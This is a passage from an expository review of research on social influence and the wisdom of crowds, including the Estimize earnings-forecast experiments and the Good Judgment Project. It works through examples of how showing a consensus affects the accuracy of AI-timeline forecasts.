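Gürçay and colleagues saw the same pattern. On all 16 questions, the person with the worst first estimate in each group changed it more than the others did. This is partly because the worst estimate is usually far from the median, so it moves a long way even if the person gives the group no more weight than others do. Their model assumes that less confident people give the group more weight. In the model, someone in a group of ten who thinks six members will do worse gives 60% weight to their own estimate and 40% to the median. If their estimate is 2040 and the median is 2030, they answer 2036.

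### Why individuals gain even when the group loses

Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, put these results into one framework by applying the diversity prediction theorem before and after people see one another's answers. The theorem implies that when the variance of the answers falls, individuals' average squared error rises only if the group's squared error rises by more than the variance falls.

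They also derived how far the group's mean will move. Measured in standard deviations of the blind answers, the shift equals the inequality of people's influence (its standard deviation divided by its mean) times the correlation between influence and the signed error of the blind answer. Suppose blind AI dates have a standard deviation of 10 years, inequality of influence is 0.5, and the correlation between influence and lateness is −0.4, so that people with earlier dates have more influence. The mean then moves two years earlier. Whether this helps depends on whether the blind mean was too late.

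Some people can have more influence than others even if everyone is equally visible, because people who refuse to revise pull the rest of the group towards them. Pilgrim and Becker distinguish between influence that goes to accurate people, which usually helps, and influence that goes to people whose answers are close to the average, which usually hurts because the group stays where it started or moves further from the truth. Too much influence for the most accurate members can also make the group less accurate, since the best person in a group is often less accurate than the group's average.

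The test of the framework used pooled data from six earlier papers, including the Zurich experiment, the Pennsylvania discussions and the 2017 networks. The variance of estimates fell in 90% of 2,236 group trials. People who revised their estimates were more likely to improve than to get worse, even where the group's mean had worsened, except in the centralised network, where individuals in worsening groups did no better than chance.

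The most accurate quarter of participants also gained. Pilgrim and Becker ranked each person by their answers to other questions, because someone ranked highly for a lucky first guess is likely to do worse on the second. Their formula for the best weight on one's own view shows why experts should still take the group's answer into account. If the group's and the individual's errors are independent, that weight is the group's error variance divided by the sum of the two error variances. Suppose the mean of 100 forecasts is typically wrong by 4.6 years, as in the earlier example with a correlation of 0.2. An expert who is typically wrong by three years should give that mean a weight of about 30%, and an ordinary forecaster who is typically wrong by ten years should give it 83%. If everyone uses these weights and a survey then averages the revised forecasts, the average loses most of what the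 ordinary forecasters knew.

### Answers given one after another

In all the experiments described so far, people gave their own estimate before seeing other people's answers. Visitors to a website that already shows the median may never form their own estimate. Frey and van de Rijt (2020), in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision-Making*, studied this case using questions with two possible answers, such as which of two shapes has the larger area.

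In the laboratory, groups of about a dozen people took turns answering 30 questions. In one condition, people could see how many earlier members had chosen each answer, and in the other they could not. Across eight sessions, each condition included 200 questions that most people got right on their own, 25 per session. The majority was right on 179 of these when people answered independently and 160 when they could see the earlier votes. Independent majorities were right more often in seven sessions and equally often in the other. Individual votes, however, were more accurate when people could see the counts.

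In an online version with groups of up to 100 people, later voters eventually overturned an early mistake on easy questions, but wrong majorities on hard questions persisted with no sign of correction. Frey and van de Rijt explain this with a model in which a group has two stable states if 60% of people would be right on their own and influence is moderately strong. Nearly everyone answers correctly in one state, and only 19% do in the other. The first few votes largely decide which state the group reaches.

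The effect can reverse when most people start out wrong. On questions that most independent voters got wrong, the majority of 100 people voting blind was right only 9% of the time, compared with 30% when people could see earlier votes. Groups of 15 showed no such gain. A large blind vote on such a question is almost certain to be wrong, but when votes are visible, the early ones are occasionally right and later voters follow them.

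In theory, cascades should be worst on two-way questions, so *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale* (Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues, 2019) is a useful check. The researchers asked 1,000 questions on 50 topics, 20 numerical and 30 multiple-choice, and collected about 510,000 answers from 1,707 people on Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The topics ranged from the populations of countries to the identity of musical instruments, and five asked for the probability of a future event. People were randomly assigned to see no earlier answers, the three most recent answers, the three most confident answers, or the running consensus, which for numerical questions was the median so far. In every condition, the first three people to answer each question saw no earlier answers.

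The researchers scored the group's answer (its median or most popular choice) by the percentage of independent respondents it beat.

| What people saw | Numerical: share of individuals beaten | Numerical: group's average error | Multiple choice: share of individuals beaten | Multiple choice: group correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Three most recent answers | 69% | 17% | 60% | 72% |
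| Three most confident answers | 67% | 16% | 59% | 71% |
| Running consensus | 63% | 19% | 57% | 67% |

Only showing the running consensus made the group's rank significantly worse, by three points on both kinds of question. This happened because groups that saw the consensus did not recover when the first three people happened to give poor answers, even though people could see how few answers the consensus was based on. Groups that saw recent or confident answers did recover. A likely explanation is that three recent answers are soon replaced by newer ones, while a running median still includes the early answers.

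The numerical results are less one-sided than this suggests. The group's average error was 19% with the consensus visible and 22% without it, so by that measure the display helped. A few very large misses can raise an average error without affecting ranks. Seeing the consensus may therefore have prevented some very inaccurate medians while making the typical one a little worse, but Simoiu and colleagues base their conclusion on ranks, which can't show whether this happened. On multiple-choice questions, both measures fell. A field trial with earnings forecasts tests the same kind of display among people who forecast regularly.

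### When the shared number is itself wrong

A consensus can also mislead because someone has recorded or reported it incorrectly. In *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition*, Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) tested how much it matters where such an error enters. They recruited 600 people to work online in groups of four, and each group estimated the temperature of a room over 25 rounds. A separate experiment gave the same task to AI agents based on GPT models. An on-screen thermometer always showed the correct value, but participants had been told it might be unreliable. The scale ran from 50 to 250 with no unit, so the reading often clashed with what people expect of a room, and many began with estimates that were too low.

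From the second round, participants also saw one another's previous estimates. In one condition, they saw the exact estimates. In another, the software added a random error of up to five points separately for each reader. In the third, it added the error before storing the estimate, so several readers could see the same wrong number.

Groups with errors in the stored record spent more rounds clustered tightly around a wrong value than groups with separate reading errors. Participants followed their peers no more strongly when the errors were stored, but following did more harm because the errors were shared. In a group of four, separate errors give the average signal one-twelfth the variance of a single error, because twelve independent errors partly cancel. Stored errors give it one-quarter, three times as much. Groups with separate reading errors were sometimes even better at correcting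 a mistaken consensus than groups that saw accurate estimates.

Unlike the human participants, the GPT agents were not especially vulnerable to errors in the common record, though they reported lower confidence when the social information was noisy. For AI timelines, the result for humans suggests that a misreported survey median, repeated in the press, would do more damage than the same number of private misreadings, because every later respondent would start from the same mistake.

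### What decides whether the group gains

Timing has the clearest effect. Groups whose members first answered blind and then revised mostly stayed as accurate or improved, while groups that answered in sequence and could see a running total sometimes got stuck on an early error. Equal influence also helps, but it does not always improve accuracy. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that a network's effect depends on how unequal influence within it combines with the spread and skew of people's first answers. Almost any movement worsens a blind average that is nearly right, but when the average is far off, a few influential people on the same side of it as the truth can improve it a lot.

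Whether forecasters see the mean or the median matters most when answers are skewed. AI dates usually are, because nobody can forecast a date in the past but some people will say 2090. Suppose five people forecast 2028, 2030, 2032, 2040 and 2090. Their median is 2032 and their mean is 2044. If they see the mean and all move halfway towards it, the median becomes 2038. If they see the median and all move halfway towards that instead, the median stays at 2032 but the mean becomes 2038.

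Whether such a move improves accuracy depends on where the true answer is. In the Zurich experiment, typical guesses were too low and the displayed mean was too high, so seeing it happened to pull people toward the truth. Lorenz and colleagues warned that this might not hold for other questions. AI forecasters' dates have tended to be too late, so showing them a mean raised by a few very late dates would probably have pushed their median further from the truth. In *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021) found that people gained about as much accuracy from seeing an average as from seeing every answer, so showing the usual single figure need not be worse than showing a full list. With skewed dates, the type of average shown and whether the group starts too early or too late matter more.

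## Estimize: earnings forecasts made with and without the consensus in view

People who forecast regularly and build a public track record might treat a displayed consensus more carefully than students in a laboratory do. Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied such forecasters on Estimize, a website where anyone can forecast a company's quarterly earnings per share. Companies soon publish their actual earnings, so the researchers could score individual forecasts and the consensus separately.

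Estimize opened in 2011, and by the end of 2015 it had more than 10,000 regular users. For each company's quarterly earnings release, the site had a page with past earnings, the average forecast of Wall Street analysts, the current Estimize consensus and a list of every user's forecast. The site also recorded which pages each user opened, so Da and Huang could tell whether someone had spent more than five seconds on the release page before forecasting.

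Estimize gave users a reason not to copy one another. It awarded points for beating the Wall Street consensus, and both the rewards and the penalties rose steeply for bold forecasts. It kept the exact formula secret, which made the system hard to game.

### What the site's records showed

The main sample runs from March 2012 to March 2015 and contains 38,115 forecasts by 2,516 users for 2,147 earnings releases. A third of the users were financial professionals and a fifth were students. The median release had 15 forecasts. On average, users opened the release page before making 36% of a release's forecasts.

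Forecasts that users made after viewing the page were 0.74 cents closer to actual earnings than other forecasts for the same release. When Da and Huang compared forecasts by the same user, the gap shrank to 0.27 cents, so most of the difference came from which users opened the page.

Da and Huang also estimated how much weight users gave to their own evidence. Forecasters who give it too much weight tend to be too high when they are above the consensus and too low when they are below it. The stronger this pattern, the greater the excess weight. Suppose a user's own evidence points to 50 cents, the consensus is 40, and the user's evidence deserves a 40% weight, so the best forecast is 44. The estimates imply that the user would forecast about 47 without opening the page and about 45 after opening it. Users were overconfident either way, but those who looked came closer to the best individual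 forecast.

The consensus was less accurate when more forecasters had looked at it. In Da and Huang's main estimate, it missed by 3.8 cents more when every forecaster had opened the page showing it than when none had. This would be a large effect, since the median error was three cents. But users may have looked more often when a company was hard to forecast. When they measured the consensus error relative to Wall Street's error on the same release, the difference was only about 0.8 cents.

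They also split the forecasts for each of 2,127 releases into those made after looking at the page and those made without looking. The average of the forecasts made without looking was closer to the truth in 59% of releases, although the individual forecasts made after looking were more accurate in 54%. The comparison of averages somewhat favours the forecasts made without looking, because there were usually more of them and averaging more forecasts cancels more error. The late consensus was also more likely to miss in the same direction as the early one when more of the forecasters in the last five days had opened the page.

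### The 2015 experiment

Users who opened the page may have had less information of their own, which would make their average forecast worse even if the page had no effect. To rule this out, Da and Huang ran an experiment with Estimize in the second and third quarters of 2015. They randomly chose companies, then randomly chose some of the users arriving at those companies' pages to see a version without the Estimize consensus or other users' forecasts. After a user entered a blind forecast, the site restored the full page and the user could revise.

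The blind page still showed Wall Street's consensus. The experiment therefore measured the harm from showing people their own group's forecast when they could already see a respectable public one. AI forecasters are in a similar position if a survey hides its median but they have read the median of an earlier survey.

The researchers matched each blind forecast with the one closest in time by a different user who could see the full page, and dropped pairs more than 24 hours apart. They kept the 103 releases with at least 15 pairs. The two groups had similar shares of professionals and similar past accuracy. Users who saw the blind page were more likely to submit a forecast than those who saw the full page.

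In a pilot covering the first 13 releases, half of the blind users revised their forecasts within ten minutes. Their forecasts before and after seeing the consensus could therefore also be compared. A regression on 104 of these forecasts suggests that users moved a little over halfway from their blind forecast to the consensus.

| Comparison | Individual forecasts | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts made with and without opening the page, 2,127 releases | More accurate with the page in 54% of releases | More accurate without it in 59% of releases |
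| Random blind users and matched users who could see the page, 103 releases | More accurate with the page, by 0.2 cents on average | More accurate blind in 62 of 103 releases |
| Same users before and after seeing the page, 13 pilot releases | More accurate after seeing it in 10 of 13 | More accurate blind in 10, after seeing it in 2, one tie |

The direction is the same in all three rows, but the evidence is weaker than Da and Huang's significance tests suggest. They report a p-value below 0.0001 for the 62 wins in 103. A sign test, which calculates how often a fair coin would do at least as well, gives about 0.02. For individual companies, they removed one user at a time and checked whether the same consensus stayed ahead. This check shows that no single user decided the result, but a different set of users might still have reversed it.

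The gains in the pilot were also small. For Apple, the blind consensus missed by 7.44 cents and the revised one by 7.45. The blind consensus was more accurate for ten companies, by a median of about a fifth of a cent. Those ten gains total 3.2 cents, but the two losses also total 3.2 cents, almost entirely because of the drug company Gilead. Hiding the consensus in the pilot therefore made the group more accurate in most cases but did not reduce its average error.

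### The switch to blind forecasting

Because of the pilot, Estimize changed its site in November 2015 so that users could see other people's forecasts only after entering their own. The company told users that their estimates might be less accurate than their peers' average but would still help build a better consensus.

Da and Huang then compared the Estimize consensus with Wall Street's for the same companies in the same quarter of the year, before and after the switch. The Estimize consensus was closer to actual earnings 56.7% of the time before March 2015 and 64.1% of the time after the switch. The improvement was largest for releases with ten forecasts or fewer, where the share rose from 54.9% to 64.2%. For releases with more than 30 forecasts, it rose only from 62.4% to 66.7%, which could easily be chance.

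University press accounts, such as Roddel's *Following the crowd* (2019), present 64% and 57% as the results with other people's estimates hidden and visible. The figures come from two different periods, and other things may have changed in between, such as the users' experience or the quality of Wall Street's forecasts. Da and Huang ruled out one alternative, that Estimize improved because more people were forecasting. But even before the switch, users made almost two-thirds of forecasts without opening the release page, so the change can have directly affected only a minority of forecasts. The randomised experiment is better evidence that the display caused harm, and the comparison over time shows that accuracy did not fall when Estimize removed it.

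According to Shulman's *Estimize Part Two* (2024), Estimize still used this rule in December 2024 and let people revise as often as they liked after seeing the consensus. Clients of its partner, the broker Interactive Brokers, could see the consensus without forecasting first. Da and Huang analyzed each user's most recent forecast. If a site uses only the latest forecasts, a user's first revision replaces their blind forecast with one made after seeing the consensus, and much of the benefit of asking blind may disappear.

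### Influential users

Some users affected the consensus far more than others. Da and Huang measured influence with PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages. A user scored highly if many people viewed their forecasts, especially people who were widely viewed themselves. They also tried three simpler measures, including how many forecasts a user had made, and got similar results.

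A user's accuracy had no effect on this influence score, though elsewhere the same paper describes influential users as more accurate on average. Other users followed the influential ones. Those who opened a release page gave less weight to their own evidence, and the reduction was about two-thirds larger when many influential users had already forecast. When influential users raised their forecasts early, the later consensus tended to rise too.

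Da and Huang used share prices to find cases where influential users were probably wrong. When such a user raised a forecast on a day the company's shares did unusually badly, the final consensus tended to become less accurate, and when the user lowered it, the consensus tended to improve. A single revision changed the accuracy by a fraction of a cent. On AI questions, a well-known forecaster who answers early could have the same kind of influence, and the others would have no share price to help them spot a mistake.

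### How a public number crowds out private information

Seeing the consensus can make individual forecasts more accurate while making the group's average less accurate. Suppose 104 people forecast when AI will reach a stated level. Each person's private estimate is typically wrong by 10 years, and the errors are independent. The first four answer without seeing any other forecasts, so their average is typically wrong by 10/√4 = 5 years. The other 100 then see this average.

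By Pilgrim and Becker's formula, the best weight on the displayed average is 10²/(10² + 5²) = 80%, which leaves 20% for the forecaster's own estimate. Let C be the error of the displayed average and e the error of one person's private estimate. The error of that person's final forecast is

0.8C + 0.2e

The expected squared error is 0.64 × 25 + 0.04 × 100 = 20, so the typical individual error falls from 10 years to about 4.5.

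When a survey averages the 100 forecasts, the e terms largely cancel because they are independent, and their contribution to the expected squared error falls from 4 to 0.04. The C term is the same in every forecast, so it still contributes 16. The average is therefore typically wrong by √16.04, or about 4 years. If the 100 people had answered without seeing the consensus, it would typically have been wrong by 10/√100 = 1 year.

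| 100 later forecasters | Blind | After seeing the first four's average |
|---|---|---|
| Typical individual error | 10 years | 4.5 years |
| Correlation between two people's errors | 0 | 0.8 |
| Variance of the forecasts | 99 | 4 |
| Typical error of their average | 1 year | 4 years |

The diversity prediction theorem accounts for the whole change. The average squared individual error falls by 80, from 100 to 20, but the variance falls by 95, so the group's squared error rises by 15. Recruiting more people would not help, because four-fifths of every new forecast would rest on the same four people's evidence. The display does improve the later forecasts' average when the group is very small. If only three people answered after the first four, their average would typically be off by 4.2 years instead of 5.8. The two methods are equally accurate with six later forecasters, and blind answers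 are more accurate with more than six.

None of the 100 could improve their own forecast by ignoring the displayed number. But using it makes the group's average less accurate, which hurts everyone who relies on that average, including the forecasters themselves. If the survey collected all 104 estimates before showing anyone an average, everyone would then get a number that is typically wrong by only one year. Showing an average early modestly improves people's forecasts right away but prevents this larger improvement.

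The example assumes that the displayed figure never changes, but on Estimize it changed with every new forecast. An earlier version of *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2015) models that case. Each person mixes their private estimate with the running average, so the final consensus gives more weight to the estimates of those who came first. If ten people in turn each move halfway towards the running average, the first person's private estimate makes up 35% of the final consensus and the tenth person's makes up 5%. In a group of 100, the first person's share is still 11%, compared with 1% in a blind average.

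A running average keeps improving as people join, because every forecast adds some new evidence. This may be why the switch to blind forecasting helped least for releases with more than 30 forecasts. For a website's running median of thousands of AI timeline forecasts, the increase in error could also be smaller than the fourfold increase in the example, as long as people still give their own evidence some weight.

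### Recovering the lost information

An aggregator who knows the weights can reverse the damage. Suppose the first four people's average is 2045, and the next 100 people have private estimates averaging 2041. Their final forecasts average 0.8 × 2045 + 0.2 × 2041 = 2044.2. Anyone who knows that people gave 80% weight to 2045 can subtract that part and divide the rest by 0.2:

(2044.2 − 0.8 × 2045)/0.2 = 2041

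The private average is the same as if nobody had seen the display. Da and Huang make this point about their model, but note that the weights are usually unknown and that small mistakes about them matter. An aggregator who assumes a weight of 90% gets 2037, while one who assumes 70% gets 2042.3. An error of half a year in the average of the final forecasts also becomes an error of two and a half years in the result.

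The forecasts themselves do not reveal the weights. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017 version) explains why.

The weight an aggregator gives a forecast applies to both its shared part and its private part, so no weighted average can raise one without the other. To do that, the aggregator needs a second piece of information from each person.

*Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (Palley and Soll, 2019) describes a method called pivoting, which separates people's private evidence from the information they share. Each person gives their own forecast and guesses the average forecast of everyone else. Someone whose private evidence points to an earlier date than the shared information will forecast an earlier date, but will expect other people to stay closer to the shared view. If the average forecast is earlier than the average guess, the group's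 private evidence points earlier still, so pivoting moves the estimate further in that direction.

Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, gives the formula for a large group. Let f be the average forecast, g the average guess about others, p the share of people who have private information and w the weight that those people give to it. The best estimate is

f + (f − g)/(p·w)

In the example, everyone has private information and gives it 20% weight, so p = 1 and w = 0.2. A person who forecasts 2044 treats 2044 as the best guess of the date that other people's private evidence supports. They therefore expect the others to answer 0.8 × 2045 + 0.2 × 2044 = 2044.8 on average. Across the group, the average forecast f is 2044.2, and the average prediction of others' forecasts g is 2044.84. The difference, f − g, is −0.64. Dividing it by 0.2 gives −3.2, and adding that to f gives a corrected estimate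 of 2041.

This version still requires p and w, which an aggregator seldom knows. Palley and Soll's "minimal pivot" assumes that both equal 1, the most cautious choice, which gives f + (f − g), or 2043.6 in the example. Rilling doubles the correction and gets 2042.9. In the model, the error of f + m(f − g) is (1 − m·p·w) times the error of the simple average. Since p·w lies between 0 and 1, any m between 0 and 2 gives an estimate that can never do worse than the average, and Rilling chose 2 because it is the largest value in that range.

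Rilling compared these methods on twelve data sets. The minimal pivot beat the simple average in all of them. It cut the typical error by 29% in one experiment where people estimated how often a biased coin would land on heads, by 5% for the calories in pictured meals, and by about 1% for basketball results. The larger correction had the lowest error of all the methods in eight of the twelve sets. One of the other methods, from *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem* (Palley and Satopää, 2023), uses the same two questions to give some people's forecasts more weight than others'.

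The coin experiments also exposed a weakness in the minimal pivot. Participants saw a controlled set of sample flips, but their forecasts and their guesses about others' forecasts both leaned towards 50%. Palley and Soll believe this is because people already expected coins to be fair. As a result, the pivot helped most when a coin was close to fair and less when it was heavily biased. AI forecasters also have prior beliefs that did not come from a survey.

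Pivoting corrects only for the excess weight that a group gives to shared information. If people's private evidence is biased in the same direction, the corrected estimate keeps that bias. The second question is also most useful before people have seen the consensus, since afterwards many would probably just repeat it.

### From company earnings to AI dates

Estimize users see actual earnings every quarter, so they can learn how much to trust their own judgment and the crowd's. People forecasting human-level AI have had no such feedback. They might rely on the consensus more than Estimize users do, or they might ignore it because it has no track record either.

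Da and Huang remark in the 2015 version of their paper that full information cascades are rare in earnings forecasts because the forecasts are numbers on a fine scale. The same should hold for AI questions that ask for a year or a probability, but not for those with only two possible answers.

The most important difference may be private information. Da and Huang suggest that some Estimize users know things that Wall Street does not, perhaps because they work for the company or buy its products. Some AI forecasters have comparable inside knowledge, but many rely on the same public sources. When forecasters have little private information, showing them the consensus suppresses less of it, and may even help by giving the less informed a better starting point. In the Good Judgment Project, a large tournament on political questions, forecasters who saw the distribution of the crowd's answers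 did better, so the Estimize result is not universal.

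## The Good Judgment Project: forecasters who saw the crowd's distribution did better

The Good Judgment Project won a forecasting tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, began in September 2011. Five university groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities for world events, such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership within four months. The project recruited thousands of volunteers and ran randomised experiments on them during the tournament. In one experiment, people who could see the distribution of other people's forecasts made better forecasts than people who could not.

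### The first-year experiment

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes a tournament whose first year began with 2,246 volunteers, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Of these, 653 traded in prediction markets, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. The other 1,593 entered probabilities on a website, and the researchers randomly divided them into nine conditions of about 177 people each.

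Each of the nine conditions paired one of three ways of working with one of three training options. Independent forecasters worked alone. "Crowd-belief" forecasters also worked alone but could see the distribution of others' forecasts. Team forecasters belonged to groups of up to 25 who exchanged news articles and reasons online. For each way of working, a third of the forecasters had no training, a third took a 45-minute module on imagining scenarios, and a third took one on reasoning about probabilities.

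People chose which questions to answer and could update their forecasts until a question closed. They earned $150 for taking part, regardless of accuracy, and leaderboards showed the best scores in each condition. The researchers summed the Brier score over all possible outcomes, so on a yes-or-no question it runs from 0 to 2, twice the scale used earlier. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.5.

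Across the 85 questions that closed in the first year, team forecasters were more accurate than crowd-belief forecasters (t = 5.52), who were more accurate than independent ones (t = 5.92). With samples this large, these t-values correspond to gaps of about a third of the standard deviation between individuals. Mellers and colleagues standardised scores within each question for these tests, because some people may have picked easier questions. The table instead shows unadjusted average scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

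| Training | Way of working | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Alone | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| None | Alone, seeing the crowd | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| None | Team | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Scenarios | Alone | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Scenarios | Alone, seeing the crowd | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Scenarios | Team | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Probability | Alone | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
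| Probability | Alone, seeing the crowd | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Probability | Team | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Forecasters who saw the crowd's distribution beat independent forecasters in all nine comparisons, but mostly by a small margin. On average, their scores were about 6% lower (lower is better) than independent forecasters' scores, while team forecasters' scores were 17% lower. For untrained people in the first week, the improvement from seeing the crowd was about equivalent to giving the right answer a 54% probability instead of 53%. For people with probability training in the last week, it was equivalent to going from 62% to 66%.

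The larger gain among people with probability training may have come from their module, which taught them to average estimates from several sources and so gave them instructions for using the distribution on their screens. But each cell of the table covers fewer than 200 people, so some of the difference between cells could be chance.

Independent and crowd-belief forecasters both averaged 1.3 forecasts per question, so the crowd-belief forecasters' advantage did not come from updating more often. It also remained after the researchers controlled for the date of each person's first forecast. In the first year, the way people worked clearly affected resolution, which is how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. Mellers and colleagues report an effect of teamwork on calibration only for the second year.

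### What the individual scores leave open

Mellers and colleagues conclude that the results "strongly disconfirm the expectations of pro-independence theorists". But the argument for independence they describe in the same paper is that separate errors cancel when forecasts are combined. Their scores measure individual accuracy, which could improve just because people copied the crowd's forecast.

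Suppose five people give an event probabilities of 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%, and it happens. Their average score on the tournament's scale is 0.36, and their mean forecast of 60% scores 0.32. If all five switch to 60%, the average individual score improves by 11%, which is more than crowd-belief forecasters gained in most cells of the table. The mean forecast is still 60%, so its score doesn't change.

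Later data from the same project suggest that forecasters who saw the crowd's distribution did not copy it much. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, found that averaging the forecasts of untrained independent forecasters 30 days before a question was settled improved on their individual scores by about 0.05, or 0.10 on the tournament's scale. Untrained people who saw the crowd gained only 0.01 to 0.02. The diversity prediction theorem implies that they would have gained this much by moving about a tenth of the way to the mean. This estimate is rough because the two analyses used different sets of questions. If it is about right, showing people the crowd's distribution can have done little harm to the group's forecast, but most people missed most of the available improvement.

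In *The Good Judgment Project*, Ungar, Mellors and colleagues (2012) charted the error of combined forecasts from independent, crowd-belief and team forecasters, using five methods of combination, including a simple mean. They conclude in the text that teams did best and that both teams and prediction markets clearly beat the combined forecasts of people working alone, but they draw no conclusion about the combined crowd-belief forecast.

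They do remark, when comparing the conditions, that seeing others' forecasts helped people, contrary to what one might expect from anchoring theory. They add that the effect was similar to that of the prediction market. A market produces one price for the whole group, so they may have meant the combined forecast, but the text doesn't make this clear.

Better scores would not rule out anchoring. Suppose someone's own evidence points to 40%, the crowd's mean is 60%, and the best estimate from both is 52%. If they answer 58%, they have anchored, because they moved further toward the crowd than the evidence justifies. If the event happens, they still score better than they would have with 40%.

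The researchers dropped the crowd-belief condition in the second year, when they kept the approaches that had worked best, and randomly reassigned most of its members to the independent and team conditions. The evidence on showing people the crowd's distribution therefore comes from a single season.

### Why the project pushed combined forecasts towards 0 or 1

Ungar and colleagues give two reasons why an average of probabilities tends to be too close to 50%. First, if a well-informed person would say 90%, other people's errors can put their forecasts far below that but at most ten points above it. Second, people who know little about a question tend to answer near 50%. If half of a group knows enough to say 90% and the other half says 50% out of ignorance, the mean is 70%, although nobody has evidence against the event.

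The project corrected for this by pushing the combined forecast away from 50%, which forecasters call extremizing. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, give a formula that turns a combined probability p into

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

The formula raises the odds to the power a. If a = 1, nothing changes. If a = 2, odds of 7 to 3 (70%) become 49 to 9 (84%). Ungar and colleagues also used a transformation with a single strength setting, where 1 means no change, and chose values between 3 and 4. They got better results by averaging the forecasts and then transforming the average than by transforming each forecast before averaging.

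*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) credits the project's extremizing algorithm with a 35% improvement over simple averaging. It credits training with about 10%, and teamwork or markets with another 10%.

How far to push a combined forecast toward 0 or 1 depends on how much information the forecasters share. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, illustrate this with a basket that holds one fair coin and one coin with two heads. Someone draws a coin at random, and two people each see one flip land heads. Each correctly gives a probability of 2/3 that the coin has two heads. If they saw the same flip, the best combined forecast is also 2/3. If they saw different flips, it is 4/5, because together they have two pieces of evidence.

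If the two forecasters saw different flips, the formula with a = 2 gives the right answer, turning 2/3 into 4/5. If they saw the same flip, the forecast should stay at 2/3. An aggregator who sees only the two forecasts of 2/3 can't tell which case applies.

If the two people see different flips but the second also sees the first one's forecast, the second should answer 4/5, because that forecast reveals the first flip. The mean of the two answers is 73%, and pushing it with a = 2 gives 88%, although two heads justify only 80%. An aggregator who keeps the setting that worked for blind forecasts will therefore be overconfident about a group that saw its own consensus.

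Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar also derive how the correction changes with overlap. They convert each probability into a position on a bell curve, average the positions, multiply the average by a factor, and convert the result back. If N forecasters each use a share δ of all the relevant information, and any two of them have a proportion λ of theirs in common, the factor is

γ√(1 − δ) / √(1 − δγ), where γ = N / ((N − 1)λ + 1)

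The table applies this to ten forecasters who each use 5% of the relevant information and whose average forecast is 60%.

| Information any two forecasters share | Multiplier | Best combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.8 | 83% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 68% |
| 80% | 1.2 | 62% |
| 100% | 1.0 | 60% |

The project's data fit this pattern. The 2014 paper notes that the average forecast of a team of superforecasters often needed little or no extremizing, and attributes this to how much they knew and shared. The 2022 analysis formed crowds of ten from team members and people working alone, then compared plain averaging on the bell-curve scale with a method that treats some of the disagreement as a sign of different information. The second method did worse when nearly everyone in the crowd came from the same team. Its extra extremizing depended on private information that teammates no longer had, and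 their remaining disagreement was mostly noise.

### Later tournaments

In the project's third year, Dana and colleagues studied 535 volunteers whom the project had randomly assigned to a prediction market. Traders saw the latest price and the best current offers. Before each trade, they had to state how likely they thought the event was, so they gave these estimates with the market's consensus in view.

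On 113 yes-or-no questions, market prices scored 0.227 on the 0-to-2 scale, and the simple mean of stated beliefs scored 0.283. The score for beliefs improved to 0.210 once the researchers dropped old ones, gave more weight to people with good records, and pushed the result toward 0 or 1. The mean of prices and these adjusted beliefs also scored 0.210, significantly better than prices alone.

Dana and colleagues infer that the traders' beliefs contained information that prices did not. This suggests that people who see a consensus can still report information of their own. The evidence isn't conclusive, because weighting people by their past accuracy added information that the market did not use in the same way. The experiment also had no group that couldn't see the price, so we can't tell from it how much private information seeing the price had already removed.

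Markets reward disagreement in a way most surveys don't, because a trader who agrees with the current price can't expect to profit by trading at it. In the crowd-belief condition, though, someone who entered the crowd's mean would have got a respectable score. The market's results may therefore not carry over well to a website that displays its median and scores people on accuracy.

The project also compared prediction markets with prediction polls, its name for surveys that ask for probabilities. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* covers more than 2,400 people and 261 events over two seasons. Market prices, which everyone could see, were more accurate than the simple mean of the polls, but team polls beat the markets once the researchers weighted and recalibrated the forecasts. The polls had their biggest advantage at the start of long-running questions. *Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov,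 Witkowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that small, elite crowds did better than larger ones.

The Hybrid Forecasting Competition, another IARPA programme, tested how people respond to machine forecasts. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020) compared people who saw a statistical model's forecast with people who saw only the historical data. It estimates that people gave the machine's forecast 14% of the weight and their own view 86%. Forecasts varied less among people who saw the machine's forecast, with a variance of 0.052 against 0.073. More skilled forecasters relied on the machine more and were better at recognising when it would help.

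The machine's forecast did not come from the participants, so copying it could not double-count the group's evidence, but it could still give everyone the same error. Abeliuk and colleagues' simulations suggest that trusting the machine more improved accuracy when the model was good and reduced it when the model was poor, with about equal gains and losses in some cases.

### Why the earnings forecasts seem to disagree

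In the Estimize experiment, seeing others' forecasts improved individual forecasts but made the consensus worse. The tournament's crowd-belief result covers only individual forecasts, and on those the two studies agree. They would conflict only if the combined crowd-belief forecast had also been better than the combined independent one, which Mellers and colleagues did not test.

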